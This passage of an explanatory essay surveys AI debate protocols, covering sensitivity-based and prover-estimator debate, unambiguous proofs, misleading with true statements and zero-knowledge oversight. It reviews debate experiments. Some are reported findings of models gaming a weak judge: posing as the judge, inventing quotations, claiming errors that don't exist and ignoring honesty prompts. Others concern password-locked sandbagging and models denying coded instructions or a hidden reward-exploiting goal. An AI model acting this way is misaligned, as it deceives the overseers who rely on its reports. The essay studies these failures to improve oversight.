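Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol in which Bob gives no estimates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* sets out these rules:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-questions and answers each of them. Everyone has agreed on a rule for combining such answers, for example by majority vote. If her sub-answers don't lead to the answer she has already given, she loses.
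3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her sub-answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-question at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they return to step 2 with it.
5. After d splits, people answer the last question. Alice wins if they agree with her.

Suppose a claim about statistics counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of exposing a false answer. After 16 separate debates, his chance of catching her at least once is above 99%, and the judges have looked at no more than 16 papers.

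Fractional block sensitivity, the measure in step 3, extends this reasoning to other ways of combining answers. Bob gives each sub-answer a weight of zero or more. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, and Bob picks each sub-question with probability proportional to its weight.

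It takes 17 mistakes among the 66 supporting papers to change the conclusion. Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, for a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9. The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a conclusion requires A and at least two of B, C and D, and Alice says that all four are true. The conclusion fails if A is false, so A needs a weight of 1. It also fails if any two of B, C and D are false, so each of those needs a weight of 1/2. The sensitivity is 2.5, and Bob picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. He has a 40% chance of finding an error whether A is false or two of the others are.

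An argument is ρ-stable exactly when this sensitivity is at most ρ, so the protocol handles the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate. If Alice's original answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. If her answer is true and she has a suitable argument and can answer questions about it, she always wins.

### True claims that lose

Suppose instead that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. The claim is true, and Alice truthfully says "50". A single mistake would overturn her majority, so the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Bob points out that the sensitivity exceeds it, and Alice loses without anyone looking at a paper.

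The designer can set a higher limit, but then catching false claims takes more debates.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false ones if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Debates needed to catch her with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 40 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 228 |

If Alice exaggerates by saying "66" when only 50 papers support the claim, she passes step 3 and wins a single debate with probability 50/66, or about 76%. A truthful speaker with the same evidence always loses. Over 16 debates Alice would nearly always be caught, so exaggerating isn't a reliable way to defend a true claim. If only 49 papers supported the claim, it would be false, but the same exaggeration would still win a single debate about 74% of the time. Someone who samples a few papers can hardly tell these two cases apart, which is the reason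 for rejecting both.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction by arguing that, when people judge each piece of evidence imprecisely, we should be suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece. This is reasonable for a literature survey but less so for a mathematical proof, since people routinely accept long proofs even though one wrong step can ruin the result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts of their arguments in Lean, so that a computer can check every step, and debate only the rest.

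Alice may also have another argument. She needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and training in prover-estimator debate should push her towards it, because fragile arguments earn less reward. If every argument she can find is fragile, she will lose even though both debaters know she is right.

### A fixed strategy and a reply

The honest Bob who picks papers at random calculates the weights and chooses in the same way whoever Alice is, so a designer can write his program in advance. He doesn't have to find out whether the claim is true, and he doesn't say which paper is wrong. He may assert only that an argument is too sensitive, which a calculation can confirm. A truthful speaker could play this role without saying anything it doesn't believe.

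*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This is strictly true for Alice when she is right and has a stable argument, because she then always wins. For Bob, it holds only once the debate has been repeated enough times. In a single debate about the 99 papers, if Bob knew that one was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. Over enough debates, choosing at random catches a false claim almost every time, so he has almost nothing to gain from a cleverer strategy.

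Prover-estimator debate guarantees something weaker, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first, knowing that Bob will reply to it as well as he can. At equilibrium, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that provability and stability fail on very few questions and both debaters play close enough to their best. Bob's strategy is defined only as a reply to Alice's, but her honest strategy is fixed, because giving correct answers and pointing out Bob's worst error works against any Bob.

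Doubly-efficient debate requires one program for Bob that works against every Alice, while prover-estimator debate allows a different program for each Alice. An estimator who always knew the true answers could use one fixed strategy against every Alice, but obfuscated arguments are a problem because nobody can compute those answers. "Honest estimator" therefore doesn't refer to a particular program, and an observer can't tell from the rules alone whether a given estimate is the honest one.

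Random picking can expose a false answer to any individual question, whereas the best estimator limits Alice's payment only on average over a distribution of questions, so she could still profit on a few of them.

The difference matters for training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to the best reply. That may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that they settled on strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. These results show that training can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory, but they appeared a month before the corrected theorem, so they don't test the new version of the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* predicts that dominant strategies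 will be easier to train, but its results are theoretical.

### How many questions anyone has to ask

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that there are limits to how far a better protocol could reduce the number of true claims rejected. The result applies to an argument with d levels, sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, and no repeated questions at the bottom. Suppose a checker sees the whole argument, talks to Alice as much as it likes, and puts m questions to the human-judgement oracle. There is always another set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

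The example of the 66 papers shows why. If a checker looks at only one paper, some group of 17 contains that paper at most 17/66 of the time. If exactly those 17 are false, the conclusion is false too, but the checker usually sees nothing wrong. A checker that is right with probability 99%, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1,004 questions. The random-picking protocol needs about 4,700 debates, with one question each, to catch a false claim with the same probability. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d, so a better protocol could reduce only the constant factor.

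The limit counts both Bob's questions and the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can settle such a dispute with a single question to the judge, but only after the debaters have worked through every branch of the argument.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box. Avoiding the limit the way sum-check does would more or less require reading the code that produces people's answers, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers implausible. The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough.

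### Are the original examples solved?

Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates, responded to the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked whether this was because she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, or because she thought the new way of refuting them was too inefficient to matter in practice.

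Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. One could keep false claims out by "ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated", she said, but it was hard to do this and still accept honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. The honest physics arguments had dozens of parts, and an error in any of many parts could undermine the whole argument. Barnes noted that the stability condition rules out arguments of this kind.

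She made these comments before the correction, but the corrected theorem and the later protocol still require stability for completeness. Her objection still applies to the original examples. The new protocols improve on the old rules, under which a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can't expect to gain from one under the new protocols, but an honest debater with a fragile argument also loses.

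Barnes saw two ways forward. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because a competent debater can usually find a compact and stable argument for what it knows. The people in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might distinguish arguments whose flaws the debaters could find from those whose flaws they couldn't. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, which is why a proof about a primality test differs from a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor. The limit on black-box questions doesn't rule out such a protocol, because it covers only the case where Bob has to ask people to spot a false answer.

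Irving agreed with her and said he wanted more experiments with people. He also wanted datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, since most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau proposed a test of how often debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether the proof used some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that choice would look like.

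## Can a debater win with true statements and still mislead?

Four radio masts stand in a row, and neighbouring masts must use different frequencies. A prover claims three frequencies are enough, and proves it by writing down a plan that works. This is the map-colouring problem again, with frequencies in place of colours. The first mast can have any of the three frequencies, and each later mast can have either of the two that the mast before it doesn't use. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 valid plans, and a verifier accepts any of them.

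Suppose one frequency is much clearer than the others, and the prover works for the company that owns the first and third masts. Four of the 24 plans give the clear frequency to both masts. If the prover sends one of these plans, its claim is true, its proof is valid and the verdict is correct. But a verifier who then uses the plan favours the company without having considered whether to do so.

Soundness can't prevent true statements from misleading the verifier, because it only limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim. Debaters also have some choice in what they say. A player in the quantified-formula game may have several winning moves, and in the protocols built to deal with obfuscated arguments, Alice chooses how to split her claim into subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that even when verdicts are correct and reports are accurate, a debater still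 has discretion over what else the judge learns.

### Proofs with only one right message

Some protocols take this choice away. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, call an interactive proof unambiguous if the prover has only one strategy that is likely to succeed. The definition has two conditions:

- Prescribed completeness: a verifier that talks to the prescribed prover always reaches the right verdict, whether the claim is true or false.
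- Unambiguity: if a prover departs from the prescribed messages, then from that round on, whatever it does, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε.

The second condition applies to true claims as well as false ones. Sum-check meets it, and so does the graph game.

Unlike ordinary completeness, the first condition specifies what the honest prover does when the claim is false. The prover opens with a special symbol to tell the verifier to reject. It therefore concedes false claims, much as a truthful speaker would if asked directly.

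Reingold and colleagues use unambiguity to check many claims cheaply. Suppose a prover says that 10,000 statements are true when one of them is false, and suppose each true statement has exactly one valid proof, in a format that a verifier can test by reading a few positions. In outline, the check goes like this:

1. The prover sends a checksum computed from all 10,000 proofs.
2. The verifier picks a few positions at random, and the prover reveals what every proof contains there. The verifier tests these answers and compares them with the checksum.
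3. The verifier picks some of the statements at random and reads their proofs in full.

A designer can make the checksum long enough to expose a prover that gives wrong answers about up to 100 of the proofs. To hide the false statement, the prover has to give wrong answers about more than 100, and all but one of those concern true statements. If the verifier reads 300 proofs in step 3, it has at least a 95% chance of picking one that the prover answered wrongly about. The prover must then send either a valid proof, which contradicts its earlier answers, or an invalid one. In most cases the verifier catches it cheating about a true statement.

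This works only because each true statement has just one valid proof. If each had several, the prover could wait to see the positions, answer from whichever valid proofs made the checksum come out right, and later hand those proofs over in full. Reingold and colleagues left open whether a verifier can check statements with many possible proofs as efficiently.

Unambiguity is also harder to strengthen than soundness. In the sum-check example modulo 13, the verifier accepts a false total with probability 25/169 in one run, and repeating the protocol ten times reduces that probability to about 5 in a billion. But a prover with the true total can follow the protocol in nine runs, depart from it in the tenth, and still escape detection with probability 25/169. Designers can reduce this error, but the work required grows roughly exponentially with the number of rounds.

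A problem with many valid proofs needs a rule that singles one out. For the masts, the rule could be to send the valid plan that comes first in alphabetical order, which is ABAB. With four masts, anyone can see that no valid plan comes earlier. With thousands of masts in a complicated network, the prover would have to convince the verifier of this, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for such claims in general. The prover could use a long interactive proof instead, but that might take an enormous amount of computation to support a claim that was easy to check without the rule.

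An argument in English is even further from having a single right version. Two experts who agree that caffeine helps students learn may cite different studies, or the same studies in a different order. To make such debates unambiguous, a designer would have to prescribe one argument for every question, down to the wording, and give the judge a way to detect any departure from it. The judge would then have to reject good arguments for true conclusions because they weren't the prescribed ones.

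### Misleading without lying

A truthful speaker can also choose which true statements to make. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people use that choice to communicate more than they say. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will assume the garage is open, though the passer-by hasn't said so, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Grice called an unstated meaning like this an implicature. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough information and keeping to the point.

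If the passer-by knows that the garage closed an hour ago, he has misled the driver without lying. Jennifer Saul examined this difference in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012). On her account, whether someone has lied depends on what they said, in a fairly strict sense of "said", and not on everything they conveyed. She doesn't think misleading is generally morally better than lying. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The person at her bedside saw him yesterday, when he was happy and healthy, but knows that he has since died. Telling her only about yesterday seems no better than saying that he is fine.

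A truthful speaker is allowed to do what the passer-by did, because the passer-by believes there is a garage round the corner. One could extend the rule to cover implicatures, but what a remark implicates depends on what the listener takes for granted, so the extended rule would be much harder to apply. It might also forbid too little, since a speaker can mislead by leaving something out without hinting at anything.

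American courts have also had to distinguish false statements from true but misleading ones. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), reasoning that it was up to the lawyer to notice the evasion and ask again.

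Debate relies on a similar remedy, with the opponent in the lawyer's role. Alice and Bob are both trying to win, so the judge has no reason to assume, as Grice's driver did, that either is being as informative as possible. The judge can therefore help too, by asking why Alice made a particular point instead of a stronger one. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from such suspicion.

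### What silence reveals

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because customers can ask for a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising.

In a small example, a product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the buyer pays whatever she expects the quality to be. The seller has a certificate that states the quality. He can show it or stay silent, but he can't forge it.

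1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average quality and pay 2. A seller with quality 3 does better to show his certificate and get 3.
2. Silence now means quality 1 or 2, so the buyer pays 1.5 to a silent seller. A seller with quality 2 therefore shows his certificate as well.
3. Only sellers with quality 1 have any reason left to stay silent, so the buyer pays a silent seller 1.

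The seller with quality 1 gains nothing by staying silent, because the buyer infers from his silence exactly what she would have learned from his certificate. The same reasoning holds even if the three qualities aren't equally likely, because whenever silent sellers differ in quality, the best of them is worth more than the average and does better by showing his certificate.

Milgrom proves that a seller with many pieces of data, who may be vague but can't say anything false, reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. This holds at every equilibrium in which the buyer responds sensibly to whatever she hears. If the seller says that the quality is "at least 2", for example, the buyer concludes that it is exactly 2, because a seller with quality 3 would have said so. The buyer in this model assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so he can't mislead her by omission.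 Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

That conclusion assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Suppose instead that half the sellers at each quality level have no certificate and can't prove that they lack one. (Milgrom suggests studying a seller who may lack information, but doesn't pursue it.) Out of every six sellers, three have no certificate, and their average quality is 2. A fourth has a certificate for quality 1 and hides it. These four silent sellers have a total quality of 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so the buyer pays 7/4 = 1.75. Sellers with certificates for 2 or 3 still do better by showing them.

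The seller who hides his certificate now gets 0.75 more than his product is worth. The buyer knows some silent sellers are doing this, and she doesn't overpay on average, but she can't tell which sellers are hiding a certificate. A judge faces the same difficulty when a debater doesn't mention something, because the debater may be hiding it or may never have known it.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. Suppose a product has ten test scores and she has time for three. In one equilibrium, the seller always shows the three best, and the buyer infers that the other seven are no better than the worst she has seen. If she sees 9, 9 and 8, she knows that the rest are at most 8, but not whether they are all 8s or all 2s. The seller hasn't fooled her about his motives, but she is still missing most of the evidence. Debate is meant for judges who can't read everything,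 so this version of the model is more relevant to it.

### When the other side speaks up

An opponent can supply what the seller leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when everyone's evidence is verifiable. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows enough about the issue and what the parties want, one party may be enough, as with the single seller. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition doesn't generally solve the problem, but it can help a great deal when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

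Suppose a naive buyer draws no conclusion from silence and pays 2 whenever the seller is silent. A rival who wants her to pay as little as possible has a copy of the certificate.

| Quality | What the naive buyer pays if nobody speaks | Who gains by showing the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | The seller |
| 2 | 2 | Nobody, but the price is already right |
| 1 | 2 | The rival |

The naive buyer now pays the right price every time without thinking about anyone's motives. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a general condition that Milgrom and Roberts identified. If, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known, then all the facts are revealed.

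In a debate, an opponent can correct a misleading omission only if he knows the omitted fact and can establish it in the time available. Suppose Alice argues against Bali by correctly reporting that three visitors complained about the rain last month. Bob can rebut her if he knows that 200 others praised the weather and can produce their reviews. If he has never seen the reviews, her point stands, even though she has said nothing false.

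Sometimes neither debater has a reason to mention a relevant fact. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the trips to Alaska and Bali use an airline that often cancels flights. Cancellations count equally against both trips, so mentioning them wouldn't help either debater win. A traveller who would rather stay home than risk a cancellation never finds out. Although zero-sum scoring gives the debaters opposite interests in who wins, it gives neither a reason to reveal facts that wouldn't change the verdict.

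The radio masts raise the same problem. An opponent trying to show that three frequencies aren't enough gains nothing by pointing out that the plan favours one company. If the question were which of two plans is fairer, the favouritism would affect the verdict, so the opponent would have reason to mention it. A designer can therefore draw out omitted facts by asking a question whose answer depends on them, if the designer knows what to ask about. A published safety case for debate also mentions true but misleading claims. These are hardest to counter when the verdict doesn't depend on what the debater left out.

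### Secrets that a debate can't keep

A judge can also learn too much. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company that has used AI to design a drug. The company wants a business partner to believe that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The partner wants to check the claim, but the company doesn't want her to learn anything else.

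Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the check depends on an outside source of answers, such as a laboratory or a physician. It remains impossible even if the verifier may spend much longer on the check than the original computation took, or if the company requires only that the partner can't work out the whole secret.

The proof uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled in at random with passes and fails. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test. The table has too many rows to search for one. A cheat could pick any molecule and behave exactly as an honest prover would if that molecule had passed everything. The verifier can expose the cheat only by looking up one of that molecule's results, which requires knowing the molecule. So if a protocol reliably catches cheats, the verifier must also learn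 the molecule from an honest prover.

A second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the molecule, either of them can simply tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, one can treat Bob and the judge together as a single verifier, and the same proof applies. (This assumes that Bob's honest program is reasonably fast.)

The theorem is about the worst case. It relies on a table of random answers, but a particular question may have enough structure for a private check.

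Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the result. The laboratory attaches a digital signature to each test result, which anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The prover collects the signed results and gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it holds ones showing that the molecule passes. The verifier doesn't have to ask the laboratory about the molecule, so it doesn't need to know which molecule it is. This needs only one prover and a standard cryptographic assumption, but the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results. The partner learns only that the molecule passes the tests named in the claim, so she still has to ask why the company chose those tests.

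## What have experiments with trained provers and debaters measured?

Most experiments with trained provers and debaters have measured verdicts. When a debater argues for the right answer and wins, the verdict is correct, but that doesn't show whether the debater played the strategy its designer intended or believed what it said, so each of these needs its own measure. The main tests of whether models say what they believe took place outside debates.

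### Training a prover

Sum-check specifies the honest prover's program. A neural network has to learn its role, usually without being given the correct messages. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore start from rewards. Like Merlin, their prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. Their verifier is rewarded when its verdict is correct. They prove that the two networks form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The theorem concerns worst-case error over inputs, not average error.

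In one experiment, a prover claimed that two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic, and the verifier had limited ability to tell by itself. The verifier can check the claim with a simple method, which is to pick a random point in one graph and see whether the prover can find a matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognise true claims almost perfectly. Verifiers that watched a debate didn't improve, probably because the method is harder to learn when two provers compete.

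Their other experiment was closer to real work. They took two human solutions to each of a set of programming problems and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning on their own exchanges. Questioning one prover, or two provers that couldn't talk to each other, made the verifier about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone, while debate helped less.

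Average accuracy doesn't show how many of a verifier's errors would persist under repetition, and those errors matter most to a proof system. Suppose two verifiers are both right 90% of the time. One has a 10% chance of error on every program, so running it ten times and taking a majority vote removes nearly all its mistakes. The other is always wrong about the same tenth of the programs, so repetition doesn't help. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore ran each test program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols left far fewer such programs than the verifier did alone. Debate did particularly well after they changed the training so that the right answer replaced the verifier's guess in some exchanges.

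These measures all concern verdicts. They don't establish soundness, because soundness has to hold against every possible prover and the experiment tested only the provers that training produced.

A designer can also write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. Goldwasser did this with Amit, Paradise and Rothblum in 2024, in work on models that prove their own correctness. One way to train such a model is to show it transcripts of proofs that the verifier accepted. A model that finds greatest common divisors, for example, might be given 30 and 42 and output the answer 6, along with the numbers 3 and −2 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. This equation shows that any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger.

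This method comes closest to training a network to be an honest prover, because the transcripts show it what to send. But an accepted proof shows only that the answer is correct, not that the model followed the transcripts. The proof would also be accepted with the numbers 10 and −7, since 10 × 30 − 7 × 42 is also 6.

Also in 2024, Kirchner and colleagues told their provers to be either helpful or sneaky. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate over several rounds of training, and the verifier became harder to fool. A sneaky prover that offers a wrong solution is following instructions, and it is insincere only if it knows the solution is wrong. Measuring the helpful prover's accuracy and how hard the verifier is to fool would not reveal whether the sneaky prover knows this.

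Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games depend on training a powerful prover "to at least partially deceive or mislead the weaker verifier", and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

### Debates about short stories

Most of the early debate experiments used reading comprehension. In the design described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. Each debater argues for one of two answers and can show the judge certified quotations from the story. A judge who guesses is right half the time. Experimenters compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

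The results were uneven. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then reported success with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between models helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In a study that Kenton led the same year, which went beyond reading comprehension, debate beat consultancy but had only a limited advantage over a judge working alone.

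Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had the first clear success with debaters trained to win, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. An earlier attempt had not significantly raised judges' accuracy. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the 2024 training helped judges in debate but not in consultancy, and that the trained debaters used quotations more.

Such experiments typically measure the debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer, averaged over both ways of assigning the sides. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when two copies of the same model debate each other.

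Neither score measures sincerity, because the judge could be right every time even if one copy of the model argued against its own belief in every debate.

Experimenters sometimes make this explicit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used prompts that forbid each debater to "concede or abandon" its assigned statement and make winning the main objective.

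More recently, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired strong debaters with weaker judges on code, logic and maths, without training either. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues add, from the same experiments, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These tasks have answers that anyone can check. Developers have more trouble with creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where they rely on human labels or on ratings by other models, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

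### A critic with instructions to be honest

Kenton and colleagues did not assign answers to the debaters. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob criticises her solution. Both are the same language model, given different prompts. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

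The experimenters knew the right answers but kept them out of the debate training. They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice.

| How Alice trains | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the judge's votes as her reward | 72.6% |
| Against Bob, with the judge's votes as her reward | 74.7% |
| Alone, with a reward for each right answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak judge's votes and training on the right answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, based on three runs without Bob and four with him. The calculation also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the result look more certain than it is.

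Bob made a more impressive difference after the peak. Without him, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to fool the judge. She began to add comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

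Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge can tell good solutions from bad ones. If Alice is right three quarters of the time, a judge that always accepts her solutions is also right three quarters of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the facts. The coefficient declined steadily when Alice trained alone and took much longer to decline when she trained against Bob.

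In one version of his prompt, Bob is an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and he is supposed to confirm Alice's solution if it is right. Following this prompt is nearly the same as speaking truthfully, so the two meanings of "honest" almost coincide.

But Bob gets more reward when Alice loses. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, or objected that the problem didn't say whether a number had to be real. Another version of the prompt asked him for the strongest evidence against Alice and produced the same behaviour. The reward had taught him to ignore the Honest Broker prompt. By late training Alice was right on roughly three problems in four, so a competent Bob who followed that prompt would have confirmed most of her solutions.

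It is unclear whether Bob was also insincere, because the published account of his behaviour comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts and doesn't count the times he attacked a solution he thought was right. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do it reasonably well, so the model can recognise a correct solution. Bob also reasons in private before he writes to the judge, so researchers could compare his private conclusions with what he tells the judge. Attacking a solution he thought was right wouldn't always be insincere, since he could fairly criticise a skipped step while accepting the answer.

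The behaviour got worse when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and kept its replies under fifty words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Even so, Alice stayed more accurate with Bob than without him.

They also told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Alice by giving wrong answers and Bob by bringing the judge to the wrong conclusion. During training Alice abandoned her instructions and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. Bob kept claiming to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept believing him. Debate still produced good answers, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary prompts.

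These results depend on some tuning. With no limit on the length of his criticism, Bob wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which solved this problem but kept him from explaining subtle mistakes properly. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also mention a concurrent project in which accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

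### Models that barely learned to debate

Guan and Hou's main claim is more discouraging. They write that prover-estimator debate "consistently fails to elicit truthful or robust reasoning", but their measurements support a narrower conclusion.

The prover and estimator were both copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The experiments also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and a much stronger model checked the last subclaim in place of a human judge. The estimator learned from these checks using the Brier scoring rule, and the prover learned through reinforcement learning.

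The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the initial model. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

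An estimator that always outputs 0.5 gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the subclaim is true or false. That is a poor score, but the estimate may be sincere, since a model that can't tell whether a subclaim is true should output 0.5. The abstract describes agents that exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but in the reported results the prover never learned to exploit anything.

The training also differed from the theory. In the theorem, Bob loses whatever Alice earns, but this estimator was trained directly on labels from a stronger model. The debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, and their subclaims weren't stable in the way the theorem requires.

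Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because an equilibrium may exist in theory without giving a network anything to learn from as it trains toward it. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this because their models couldn't yet make coherent arguments. Testing whether debate produces truthful reasoning requires debaters that can learn the game.

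### Finding out what a model believes

To measure a model's sincerity, a researcher needs to know both what it says and what it believes. The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) gets both by asking the model twice. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, gives an example. The model has to act as a staffer on Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and a voter asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person. The researchers ask the same question in a separate conversation without the role and treat that answer as the model's belief.

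The right answer is no, so there are four possible results.

| Answer without pressure | Answer to the voter | Matches its belief | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |

A test that only checked the facts would pass the model in the last row, whose answer was true by accident, and fail the model in the third row, which was sincere but misinformed. Asking twice separates honesty from truthfulness, much as Evans and colleagues did with the bird and the plane.

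Wang and colleagues used MASK questions and four other situations in which models say things they appear to disbelieve. Each situation needs its own evidence of what the model believes.

- Harmful requests: Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the user asks neutrally, but incorrectly when the user mentions wanting to hurt someone.
- A password: the experimenters trained a model to do well on maths problems only if the prompt contains a certain password. They count the model as knowing an answer if it gets it right at least 75% of the time with the password.
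- Coded instructions: a model follows instructions in a simple cipher and denies knowing about them. It must be able to read them, because it does what they say.
- A hidden goal: a model trained to exploit flaws in a system that scores its answers denies having any such aim. Other experiments had already got it to reveal the goal.

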